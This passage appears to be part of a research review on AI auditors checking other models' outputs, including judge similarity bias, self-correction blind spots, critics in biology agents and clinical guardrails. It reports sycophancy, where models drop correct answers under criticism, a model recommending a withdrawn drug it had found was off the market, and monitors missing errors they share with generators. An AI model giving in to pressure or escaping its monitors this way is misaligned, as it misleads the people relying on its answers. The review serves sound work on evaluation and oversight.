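Goel and colleagues then had 39 models write free-text answers to difficult questions, and nine judges marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. The correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

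The effect extended to similar models from other families, so excluding judges from the generator's own family doesn't remove it. It was generally weaker for larger judges. Some of it may not come from shared errors, since a judge might also favour a familiar writing style. All nine judges were open-weight models from around 2024, but newer models may not be more diverse, since Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

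### A different design with the same errors

An auditor of an entirely different kind might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A decision model receives an output and a list of criteria, and returns a probability for each permitted verdict rather than written text. The comparison used about 5,000 judgements that people had also made, covering chemistry answers, health advice, essays and conversations.

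For each decision model, one study collected the 84 cases in which the model was most confidently wrong on rating scales. Three language-model judges had judged the same cases without seeing the model's verdict.

| | Jev's confident errors | The Decider's confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model verdicts that repeated the error | 96.0% | 86.5% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 50.3% | 47.9% |
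| Repeated by each vendor's more expensive model | 94.8% | 79.8% |

The expected share is based on how often each judge gave the same wrong verdict on other cases with the same criterion and human score. It is as high as a half because the judges have common habits, such as marking essays lower than people do.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable judgements. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on cases rated by several people, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed with one another. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, which would lead every judge to misread the scale in the same way. Changing the model won't fix shared errors caused by missing instructions or missing evidence.

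The overlap left little to gain from combining judges. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a cascade that accepts the decision model's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise uses a language model's verdict. The best cascade was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. When the second stage used the more expensive language models, the largest gain over the best single judge in either price range was 1.7 points. Majority votes among the judges brought no significant improvement.

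A cascade that starts with Jev can beat its second stage, the language model, only on cases that Jev gets right and the model would get wrong, and there were few of these. With the Decider, the main reason was instead that it was already the best single judge on most of the tests. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges with one another, so their results bear on whether to add a second auditor, but they don't measure how often an auditor repeats a generator's errors.

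### Can a model catch its own mistakes?

Many auditors are copies of the same model as the generator, which is the closest match possible. Such an auditor can miss an error because the model lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because the model has the knowledge but doesn't apply it to its own text.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by showing models the same error in different places. In one version, the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 appears in the user's message. In the other, it appears as the beginning of the model's own answer, and the model continues from there. If a model corrects the user but not itself, it had the knowledge and didn't use it. Tsui defines the blind spot as

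blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error).

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own therefore has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 models that don't reason step by step before answering. The tests ranged from trivial sums to faulty solutions to harder maths problems. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which also suggests that the models were already able to correct the errors.

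This favours a separate auditor, even one built on the same model, because it receives the generator's output as someone else's text. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may partly avoid the blind spot this way. But the 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed each one to the same model as if it came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

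That low figure doesn't prove that the models lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Tsui treats it as a lower limit, and an auditor with clear criteria and evidence might find more. Still, the models caught few of the real errors when the only change was a fresh conversation. That change may help newer models even less, because reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, showed little or no blind spot. A second copy of the model is more likely to accept their remaining errors too.

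### Shared blind spots in medicine

Medical auditors face the same danger, but the evidence for this is indirect. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies in which a language model graded medical outputs such as diagnoses, clinical notes and advice to patients. It lists shared model families as a cause of failure, because a GPT model that grades another GPT model's clinical text may give a high score to an error that neither can detect. The review bases this on earlier work and on the argument that such models share training data, and it doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs. Many of the studies could be affected, since 90 of the 134 used an OpenAI model as a judge.

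In 13 of the studies, the judges agreed with medical experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. These agreement rates are weak evidence about shared errors. If 90% of a generator's outputs are sound, an auditor that passes everything will agree with a perfect expert 90% of the time while missing every error.

Measures that correct for chance agreement are more informative. One such measure is Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In one reviewed study, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered them. A judge can evidently agree with experts on ordinary material but do badly on the material an auditor most needs to question.

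Groups of different models had agreement with people near the top of the range. A group of four reached 96% on questions drawn from medical guidelines, and a group of three reached 90% on lung-cancer care. Li and colleagues take this as support for combining different models, but the comparison is weak because the single judges in the other studies had different and often more subjective tasks, such as grading mental-health counselling.

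### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Developers most often try to avoid shared errors by choosing an auditor from another company, as CrossAudit does. The studies of overlap suggest this helps a little. A better method is to choose the auditor by how well it catches the generator's errors. The developer collects outputs from the generator that an expert or a laboratory has shown to be wrong, gives them to several candidate auditors and counts how many each one passes. This takes more work than comparing brands, but it measures the miss rate used in the formula. The candidates should also check some sound outputs, since an auditor that rejects everything would otherwise score best.

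The evidence is stronger for giving the auditor outside data. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, showing the auditor the source document helped far more than switching to another model. Measured gene activity is also independent of what either model learned in training. But checking against a database won't reveal a mistake that the generator took from that database. In medicine, only six of the 134 studies gave the judge retrieved material to check against.

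Code can remove a shared error completely if the rule behind it is right, as when a script recomputes a percentage. The protection is weaker if the same model writes both the output and the check, because one misunderstanding can affect both. The programs with the cosine fault were deterministic but still failed together. Knight and Leveson similarly warn that people who write tests may overlook the same cases as the programmers. A person who knows the field should therefore write or review the rules, especially those for unusual cases.

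Human experts are probably the best protection against errors that all models share, because they are trained differently and can check a claim in ways that a model can't, such as ordering another laboratory test. None of the studies of overlap tested this directly, though, and experts also disagree with each other. In one of the medical studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

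Experts can't read everything, so the system has to choose what they see. Li and colleagues recommend sending them uncertain and high-stakes cases. Selecting cases by their stakes is sensible, but selecting them by uncertainty is a poor way to find shared errors. In Rao and Callison-Burch's rating-scale tests, the language models were most likely to repeat Jev's errors when Jev was most confident. Sending experts only the cases on which two auditors disagree has the same weakness, because auditors that make the same error agree with each other.

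Experts should therefore also read a random sample of the outputs that passed. Suppose the auditor raises no false alarms in the invented example where half the errors are shared. It then passes 960 of 1,000 outputs, and 60 of those are wrong. A random sample of 200 passed outputs would contain 12 or 13 wrong ones, compared with about 4 if the auditor missed only 20% of the errors. The errors the experts confirm would then be used to choose the next auditor.

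## Does auditing improve biological analyses?

An audited system usually differs from a language model alone in several ways. It may have databases to search, a longer prompt, a second attempt at each answer or help from a stronger model, and any of these could explain a higher score. For example, GeneAgent named gene sets slightly better than GPT-4 alone, but the audit was also the only step that gave GPT-4 access to databases. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking and how much came from the data.

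An ablation can show whether an auditor improves an analysis, because it removes only the auditor. A fair ablation keeps the generator, the evidence and the number of attempts the same. The number of attempts matters because revision alone can improve the output. Kumar and colleagues found that simply asking two small models to revise made them follow their instructions slightly better.

### Retrieval with and without critics

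Hossain, Shoeibi and colleagues (2026) ran ablations on BIOGEN, a system that explains what groups of bacterial genes do, to aid research on antibiotic resistance. In their main test, they used gene activity from 58 *Salmonella* samples and sorted 4,679 genes into ten clusters. BIOGEN picks representative genes from each cluster and searches for them in PubMed and in UniProt, a protein database. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, then writes an interpretation from the search results.

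Three critics then score the interpretation without rewriting it. One counts how many of the genes have papers of their own, another judges whether the text agrees with the evidence, and the third looks for unsupported claims.

Hossain and colleagues mainly measured the "hallucination rate", the share of interpretations that contain no reference number for any paper or protein. They also scored how similar each interpretation was to the retrieved evidence and to KEGG's descriptions of the genes, with 1 meaning identical in meaning.

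| System | No reference number | Similarity to evidence | Similarity to KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone | 10% | not measured | not measured |
| Mistral-7B with retrieval | 0% | 0.686 | 0.323 |
| SimpleRAG, a stronger retrieval system without critics | 0% | 0.715 | 0.301 |
| BIOGEN with all critics | 0% | 0.715 | 0.342 |

Removing each critic in turn also left the rate at zero. The other two critics might have caught the failures that the missing one would have caught, but the systems with retrieval and no critics also scored zero. On this measure, retrieval therefore accounts for the whole improvement, leaving no failures for the critics to prevent. The improvement is small, because 10% of ten interpretations is one.

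Similarity to the evidence was 0.600 with all three critics and between 0.618 and 0.662 when any one of them was removed, so the critics may have made it worse. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the critics make the system more selective. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because the full system's scores in this test (0.600) and the one in the table (0.715) differed by more than removing any critic changed the score. It is also unclear how critics that only score a finished text could change its wording.

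The critics definitely add a label of "high confidence", "moderate confidence" or "suggestive" to each interpretation. The labels rank each interpretation relative to others in the same dataset. In one set of *E. coli* data, all ten interpretations were labelled "high confidence", with an average score of 0.353 out of 1. In the *Salmonella* data, the average was higher (0.446), but three interpretations received the lowest label. Hossain and colleagues warn against comparing labels across datasets, but a reader who sees only "high confidence" could easily take it as an absolute judgement.

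### What counted as a hallucination

BIOGEN's hallucination rate measures the share of interpretations that lack a correctly formatted reference number, not whether the biology is right. An interpretation typically has 5 to 15 sentences and needs only one such number anywhere to pass, so it could pass with a dozen false statements. Mistral-7B alone had no sources to cite, yet nine of its ten interpretations passed, so the test probably accepted numbers that the model had remembered or made up.

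An interpretation could also cite a real paper that contains nothing about the gene. Of the 372 records that BIOGEN retrieved for the *Salmonella* genes, 99.7% didn't mention the gene in question. Most were about the bacterium or a broad process.

The *BIOGEN* preprint (Hossain, Shoeibi and colleagues, 2025) described the result as "zero hallucination". The journal version also calls the measure a "non-verifiable identifier rate", which is more accurate, and lists a manual check of the citations as future work. No biologist assessed whether the interpretations were correct.

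Another experiment in the journal version conflicts with the first ablation. Mistral-7B again had retrieval and no critics, but this time 100% of its interpretations lacked a reference number, compared with 0% in the first ablation. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the critics turn evidence into traceable text, but the critics only score the text and can't add citations to it. A difference in the prompt is a more likely cause, because BIOGEN's usual prompt asks for a list of references and the model in this experiment wrote free-form text. If so, the instruction to cite sources may matter as much as the retrieval.

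### A critic at the start or at the end

*HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) measures the quality of answers instead of the presence of citations. Its 50 open-ended questions come from 13 published single-cell studies and use only findings that reviewers could reproduce by running code on the original data. For each question, an agent called Biomni receives the dataset, plans an analysis and runs it. GPT-4o then scores the answer from 1 to 5 by comparing its facts with the published finding. Eleven researchers who work with single-cell data also scored 25 of the answers, and their most common score was within one point of GPT-4o's on 23 of them.

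The ablation added either a plan critic, which commented on Biomni's first plan, or an end critic, which commented when Biomni was ready to finish and could propose further analysis to fill gaps. The table groups the questions by their score without a critic into high (above 4), middle (above 2 and up to 4) and low (2 or below). An answer counts as better or worse if its score changed by more than half a point.

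| Model and first score | Questions | Score, no critic | Score, plan critic | Score, end critic | Answers changed by plan critic | Answers changed by end critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 4 | 4.55 | 2.00 | 4.85 | 0 better, 3 worse | 0 better, 0 worse |
| GPT-OSS-120B, middle | 16 | 2.79 | 2.44 | 2.98 | 4 better, 9 worse | 6 better, 5 worse |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 30 | 1.32 | 1.62 | 1.91 | 7 better, 5 worse | 10 better, 4 worse |
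| GPT-OSS-120B, all | 50 | 2.04 | 1.91 | 2.49 | 11 better, 17 worse | 16 better, 9 worse |
| Qwen3-235B, high | 4 | 4.67 | 3.15 | 3.64 | 0 better, 3 worse | 0 better, 2 worse |
| Qwen3-235B, middle | 13 | 2.66 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 3 better, 8 worse | 1 better, 8 worse |
| Qwen3-235B, low | 33 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.48 | 6 better, 2 worse | 6 better, 2 worse |
| Qwen3-235B, all | 50 | 1.86 | 1.65 | 1.81 | 9 better, 13 worse | 7 better, 12 worse |

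The end critic raised GPT-OSS-120B's three-run average from 2.08 to 2.40, or about 15%. This brought the open-weight model closer to Claude Sonnet 4, which averaged 2.58 without a critic. Panigrahi and colleagues report a gain of up to 22%, which matches the single-run result in the table. But the same critic design lowered Qwen3-235B's three-run average from 1.85 to 1.73, and the plan critic lowered both models' averages. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that early feedback can disrupt a model's line of reasoning.

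The rows for high and low scores can be misleading. An agent's answers vary from run to run, so unusually low scores tend to rise on the next run and unusually high ones tend to fall, even if nothing else changes. The plan critic, for example, raised both models' low scores but lowered their overall averages. The overall averages aren't skewed this way, so they are better evidence that the end critic helped one model and not the other.

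Even GPT-OSS-120B's gain may not be due to the critic's advice, because the end critic also gives the agent a chance to do more analysis. A third condition, in which the agent is only told to check its work and continue, would show how much the advice adds.

### Debate or better marker lists?

*MAT-Cell* reports much larger gains from auditing cell labels. In its main ablation, the system chooses from a list of possible cell types. Five verifier agents debate the labels for up to three rounds, and another agent settles any remaining disagreements. The baseline is the same model, Qwen3-30B, reasoning step by step on its own about the same genes. According to the paper, the difference isolates the value of verification by several agents.

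MAT-Cell also uses Gemini 3, a stronger model, to list the marker genes expected in each cell type before the debate. The single Qwen model doesn't receive these lists. Another version of MAT-Cell, in which Qwen generates the lists itself, makes it possible to estimate how much Gemini contributes.

| System | Human cells | Mouse cells | Monkey cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone, step by step | 62.7% | 52.1% | 71.6% |
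| Debate, with Qwen's marker lists | 62.6% | 55.9% | 74.5% |
| Debate, with Gemini's marker lists | 76.4% | 82.5% | 75.9% |

With Qwen's own lists, the debate changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +3.8 percentage points. Using Gemini's lists instead added a further 13.8 points for human cells, 26.6 for mouse cells and 1.4 for monkey cells. The pattern was similar when the system had to propose the possible cell types itself. Qwen scored 58.8% alone, 59.3% with debate using its own lists and 75.5% with debate using Gemini's lists.

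Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the stronger model's knowledge. The debate may also have helped Qwen use that knowledge, and testing a single Qwen model with Gemini's lists could settle this. The results may also be mislabeled, because the figures given for Qwen's lists in an appendix are identical to Gemini-assisted results in the main text, except that the mouse and monkey columns are swapped.

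The debate made the verifiers agree more. On 200 batches of human cells, their rate of full agreement rose from 76% in the first round to 91% in the last. However, agreement was a weak sign of accuracy. Accuracy was 73% on the 177 batches that ended in consensus and 68% on the 23 that didn't, and with so few disputed batches the difference could be chance. Longer debates can also reduce accuracy. On liver cells, it was 70% with a limit of two rounds, 79% with three and 67% with four.

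### How criticism spoils correct answers

Average accuracy can hide the errors an auditor introduces, because it stays the same if the auditor corrects ten answers and spoils ten others. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks whether each answer is correct before and after criticism, which gives four possible transitions. The table shows how often each occurred when Qwen3-max answered multiple-choice questions on biomedical research.

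| First answer | After criticism | Name | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | 4.7% |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | 7.0% |
| Right | Right | Robustness | 44.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | 44.2% |

Criticism lowered the model's accuracy from 51.2% to 48.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 172 questions in which criticism corrected 8 wrong answers and made 12 right answers wrong, so the net loss could be due to chance. But those 12 were nearly one in seven of the answers that had been right. On chemistry and earth science, the same model's accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

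The critic here used template comments that challenged the answer, supported it or asked the model to check again, without giving any scientific information. The results therefore measure how readily a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. An auditor that cites a specific gene that contradicts the answer would probably cause more corrections, but its mistaken objections might also be more persuasive.

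How much criticism helps depends on how good the generator already is. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that criticism corrects and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*.

Suppose an auditor leads the generator to correct 30% of its wrong answers but also to make 5% of its right ones wrong. If half of the first answers are right, accuracy rises by 12.5 percentage points. If 90% are right, it falls by 1.5 points, because there are few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. An auditor that improved a weak model may therefore make a stronger successor less accurate, even if both rates stay the same.

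Training can improve the balance between correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones. Xu and colleagues gave models a reward of 1 for correcting an answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for making a right one wrong. They tested a model with 9 billion parameters on the biomedical, chemistry and earth science questions. Before training, criticism corrected 2.8% of answers on average and spoiled 2.7%. Rewarding only the final answer raised these figures to 3.9% and 3.7%, still almost no net gain. The full system corrected 13.5% and spoiled 4.6%.

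That system also includes a separately trained model that picks the final answer from the candidates. Without it, 8.1% of answers were corrected and 1.7% were spoiled. The model therefore raised accuracy but more than doubled the share of spoiled answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the answers are used. In a screen for possible drug targets, a missed correction and a spoiled answer may do about equal harm. In a final report, replacing a well-supported finding with a false one could be worse than leaving an existing error in place.

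### Reference answers and laboratory tests

HeurekaBench, MAT-Cell and ReCrit score an answer by comparing it with a reference that their developers treat as correct. This makes large tests possible, but the references have limits.

MAT-Cell took its reference labels from public datasets and also used them to produce its test questions. Code grouped the cells by published type, then found the genes that distinguished each group. A biologist with unlabelled cells would have to form the groups first and would probably get less distinctive gene lists. The comparison between methods is still fair because they all received the same lists, but their accuracies are likely to be lower on new data.

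HeurekaBench has stronger references because reviewers reran the analyses behind them. Rerunning them confirms that the data and code lead to the published finding, but not that a new experiment would produce the same result. When grading, GPT-4o also ignores additional findings that don't contradict the reference, so a real discovery and a plausible fabrication have the same effect on the score. The benchmark therefore can't measure whether a critic helps with new findings, for which an auditor has the least to compare against.

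None of these evaluations included a laboratory experiment, which would test an agent's claim directly on the cells. To check the label "pericyte", a biologist could stain the tissue and see whether the cells wrap around small blood vessels. If an agent concludes that a gene helps *Salmonella* survive an antibiotic, a biologist could delete the gene and measure whether the drug becomes more effective. Such experiments can also be wrong, but they don't depend on what earlier papers or annotators concluded.

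A study of auditing could limit expensive laboratory work by testing only the conclusions that the audit changed, since the others are as accurate as they were before. If an audit changed the labels of 12 out of 100 cell clusters, a laboratory could test those 12 and count how many errors the audit corrected and how many it introduced. Finding errors that the audit missed would also require testing a sample of the other 88.

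## Does auditing make clinical and tool-using agents safer?

Agents in medicine and customer service can order drugs, change bookings and issue refunds, so their mistakes can affect people directly. When developers claim that an auditor makes such an agent safer, they may mean any of three outcomes:

- **Unsafe steps blocked:** the auditor stops some share of the unsafe steps that the agent proposes.
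- **Tasks completed safely:** the agent reaches its goal without breaking a rule on the way.
- **Harm to people avoided:** fewer people get hurt than would have been hurt without the auditor.

Suppose an agent orders an antibiotic for a patient who is allergic to it. An auditor that stops the order has blocked an unsafe step, but the patient still has an infection, so the task is complete only when the agent orders a suitable drug. The auditor may not have prevented any harm, because a pharmacist might have caught the order anyway.

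An auditor can block most unsafe steps but add few safely completed tasks. In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks and proposes an unsafe step in 60 of them. The auditor blocks the step in 54 of those 60 tasks, or 90%, but the agent finds a safe way to complete only 9 of the 54. It also completes 25 of the 40 tasks in which it proposed nothing unsafe. The auditor therefore raises the number of safely completed tasks from 25 to 34, a much smaller improvement than the 90% block rate suggests.

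None of the studies in this section measured harm to people. They used exam questions, actors, simulated customers and old hospital records, so no patient or customer depended on the result.

### Stopping recommendations of banned drugs

A model may recommend a drug that was standard when its training texts were written but has since been withdrawn. Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, wrote 103 multiple-choice questions to test for this. In each question, the option that best fits older medical knowledge is a drug that is banned, withdrawn or subject to the US regulator's most serious warning. One example is rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because of heart risks.

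In the baseline, a model answered each question once, without looking anything up. The audited system used the same model in five roles. One sorted medical questions from other messages, one handled the other messages, one answered the medical question, and one extracted the drug and the condition from the answer. The fifth, the auditor, searched the web for bans, withdrawals and safety alerts. If it found one, the system marked the drug as banned and the model answered again, up to three times. If no option seemed safe, the system declined to recommend any.

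| Model | Chose the old answer, alone | Chose the old answer, audited | Error rate, alone | Error rate, audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 34% | 99% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92% | 31% | 98% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77% | 31% | 94% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 28% | 90% | 36% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84% | 26% | 99% | 36% |

This evidence concerns blocked steps, and the effect is large. Osama and colleagues report a reduction in errors of about 53%, which matches the smallest drop in the table when measured in percentage points. They define an error as recommending a withdrawn or banned drug, but the error rates are higher than the share of old answers, so the models must also have lost marks for choosing other options. Some of those options may also have been banned, but others may have been safe alternatives, since the scoring treats a refusal as the ideal result.

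The test can't measure how many good recommendations the auditor would block, because none of its questions has a safe drug as the expected answer. A system that refused every question would have scored a perfect 0%. Some refusals may also have been wrong, because doctors can still prescribe a drug that carries a serious warning.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of auditing from that of web search, which the baseline lacked. Osama and colleagues also put a few of the questions to commercial models that could search the web. In one exchange, GPT-5.3 found that a drug was off the market and recommended it anyway. These few exchanges are weak evidence, but they suggest that a model may need a separate instruction to check whether a drug is still allowed.

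Even with that instruction, more than a third of the questions ended in an error. The cause may be partly mechanical, since 14% to 26% of the calls to the individual roles produced no usable result.

### Sending difficult cases to a higher tier

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system modelled on a hospital's chain of command. One agent recruits others to play roles such as nurse, physician or cardiologist, and a second assigns them to three tiers. Each recruited agent rates the risk in the case, gives its confidence and reasons, and states whether a higher tier should take over. One agent's request is enough to start an escalation, but the higher tier may refuse the case and return it with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the assessment.

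Kim and colleagues compared the system with ten other methods on five healthcare safety tests. One of these tests, MedSafetyBench, measures how models respond to harmful medical requests. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the variation reported for each score.

| Test | One model, plain prompt | Best competing method | Tiered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | 4.42 ± 0.04 | 4.81 ± 0.08 | 4.85 ± 0.02 |
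| Red teaming | 48.5 ± 1.30 | 60.6 ± 2.55 | 64.6 ± 3.84 |
| SafetyBench | 90.8 ± 1.33 | 91.3 ± 1.79 | 92.0 ± 2.12 |
| Medical triage | 53.2 ± 3.23 | 57.1 ± 1.72 | 62.0 ± 2.21 |
| MM-Safety | 84.7 ± 1.91 | 89.2 ± 1.86 | 90.3 ± 1.20 |

The tiered system came first on all five tests, but on three of them its lead over the best competitor was smaller than the variation in the scores. The clearest gain was in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. All five tests grade single answers, and none covers a task through to its end. They are closest to the first outcome, since an unsafe answer is a step that an auditor should have stopped.

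Removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most, and giving that tier the more advanced models raised scores by over 2%. This favours using a strong auditor for the first review. If it only reviews cases that a weaker auditor escalates, it can't catch errors in the rest.

The system can also refer a case to a person. In a study with clinicians, adding expert feedback raised its triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. That improvement is larger than any in the table, but it is evidence for involving experts rather than for auditing by agents. The agents often referred cases even when their confidence was high, mainly because they had rated the risk as high or critical. This is sensible because other models are most likely to repeat the errors that a model makes confidently.

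### Leaving the advice to a physician

An auditor can recognize a type of statement more easily than it can decide whether the statement is true. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system built around the easier kind of check. g-AMIE interviews patients by text message about their symptoms and history, but it may not give them a diagnosis or recommend a treatment. A model trained to be helpful may do so anyway if a worried patient presses for an answer, so a guardrail agent reads every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice, with at most three attempts per reply.

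After the interview, another agent drafts a medical note and a message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A physician reads and edits both, then either approves the message or arranges a follow-up. The physician remains responsible for the decision.

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. Two groups of clinicians interviewed the same actors and, like g-AMIE, could not give them advice. One group was early-career physicians, and the other was nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a physician's supervision. Independent physicians then rated the results.

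| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct condition listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Good overall quality after a physician's review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The first row covers blocked steps, on which g-AMIE did about as well as clinicians accustomed to working under supervision, but 6 of its 60 interviews still contained advice it should have withheld. It is unclear how much the guardrail agent contributed, because the agent that conducts the interview was also instructed not to give advice, and g-AMIE was compared with clinicians rather than with a version of itself without the guardrail.

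The other two rows come closer to safe completion because they cover the diagnosis and the finished consultation. A language model graded the diagnoses in the second row. Vedadi and colleagues warn that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who were not used to the working arrangement.

In the final check, physicians' edits failed to improve g-AMIE's diagnoses in 93.3% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%, so human reviewers can spoil correct answers as model auditors do. Independent raters approved of the physician's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. However, reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

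### How a correct warning gets lost

Many medical systems rely on a panel of agents to catch one another's mistakes. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran six such systems on 14,400 cases, which included written questions and questions about medical images. A separate auditor model followed each discussion without interfering and looked for ten kinds of failure. The study measured how the agents reached their answers rather than any of the three outcomes, but it helps explain why a panel may fail to block an unsafe step even when one member has noticed it.

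In 98% of cases, agents repeated their first opinion instead of looking at the evidence again. In 29%, the panel trusted an agent because of its assigned role, such as "radiologist", without checking its argument. In 5%, an agent gave the correct answer but the panel settled on a wrong one. In one of those cases, the radiology side noticed on a brain scan that the ventricles, which are fluid-filled spaces, were enlarged, but two other agents thought they looked normal and the final answer followed the majority.

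Correct minority opinions lost more often in later rounds of discussion. The rate was just under 4% at the end of the first round and between 17% and 19% in the second and third. Longer discussions may not be the cause. The agents probably disagreed at first on the cases that reached later rounds, so those cases had more minority opinions that could lose.

Zhu and colleagues checked the auditor model that produced these figures against medical experts, using 200 cases in which it had reported a failure and 200 in which it had not. It was wrong in 48 of the first group and 6 of the second. Their reported detection rate of 96.5% depends on half the sample being cases the auditor had flagged. Suppose it flags a certain failure in 5% of all cases and makes mistakes at the same average rates. Out of 1,000 cases, it would correctly flag 38 and miss about 28 failures, a detection rate of about 57%.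 Rare failures such as lost warnings may therefore be more common than the study reports.

The panels improved accuracy in some combinations of system, model and test, but often lowered it where a single model already did well. A developer could protect minority warnings by letting one objection stop the process, as a failed script does in CrossAudit. This would cause more false alarms, so it makes most sense for objections that point to specific evidence, such as the enlarged ventricles.

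### Correct diagnoses, unsafe decisions

Most medical evaluations of AI grade the final diagnosis, but the decisions made before it also affect the patient. To examine those decisions, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 300 cases in stages. The cases were 96 heart patients from a Chinese hospital, 96 from the American database MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from the ASCENT collection. At each stage, an AI system received only the results available at that point and had to choose tests, treatments and next steps.

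Chen and colleagues rated each decision for the harm it could foreseeably cause, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and counted scores of at least 2 as potentially unsafe. A language model rated every decision. People with clinical backgrounds also rated a sample of 300 complete runs, and senior physicians settled the larger disagreements. The figures below are based on those human ratings.

| Source of the cases | Runs with an acceptable diagnosis that included a potentially unsafe decision |
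|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% |

An auditor that checked only the final diagnosis would have passed all of these runs. Checking each proposed action would have caught more but could still have missed the most common failure, leaving out something urgent. In the hospital cases, such omissions affected 42% of decisions. If an agent forgets a drug that prevents blood clots, there is no order to block. To catch omissions, the auditor has to compare the agent's plan with a list of what the patient needs by that stage.

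These ratings come closer to measuring actual harm than anything else in this section, but they describe only potential harm, because nobody received these treatments. In a hospital, a doctor might have rejected a bad recommendation, though doctors don't always do so. Chen and colleagues cite a study of a system used in African primary care, in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations ended up in the final medical record.

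Potential harm is also hard to judge. When ten clinically trained raters scored the same 50 errors, they barely agreed on which ones could cause moderate or severe harm. The language model rated 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the physicians' standard. If the model were used as an auditor and blocked every decision it rated unsafe, at least half of those blocks would be false alarms by that standard.

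### Does a correction make the next decisions safer?

Chen and colleagues then tested what happens after someone points out an error. They took 150 runs, stopped each at its first serious mistake and continued it from the same point with different feedback. One version of the feedback was only a rejection and a request to reconsider, while another explained the problem, the right action and the medical reason.

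| Result | Rejection only | Explained correction |
|---|---|---|
| The system fixed the error at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| It fixed the error and the whole decision was acceptable | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| A new, unrelated unsafe problem appeared within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The explanation made a large difference, and it worked equally well in ordinary prose and in a structured format. An auditor that returns only "not accepted" therefore leaves out much of the useful information it has. This fits the results on code-based guardrails in customer service, where agents seemed to do better after an error message identified the rule they had broken.

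But explained corrections were also followed by new unsafe problems more often. The difference was about 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 19), so its true size is uncertain. Chen and colleagues suggest that a correction can go out of date. Advice that fits Monday's blood test may be wrong after Tuesday's, but the system still follows it. In support, they found that unsupported claims made up 21% of the new problems after a correction and 13% after a plain rejection. A correction may also lead a system to do more, giving it more chances to make another mistake.

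Counting both stages, only 39.6% of the runs with an explained correction recovered safely, meaning that they fixed the error, made an acceptable decision and avoided any new unsafe problem. This is the study's best measure of safe completion after an audit. An auditor in real use might do worse, because Chen and colleagues selected the errors with a model that knew each patient's final diagnosis. One untested remedy would be to attach an expiry condition to each correction, such as "until the next potassium result", so that the system has to reconsider the correction when new evidence arrives.

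### Many blocks but few safe completions

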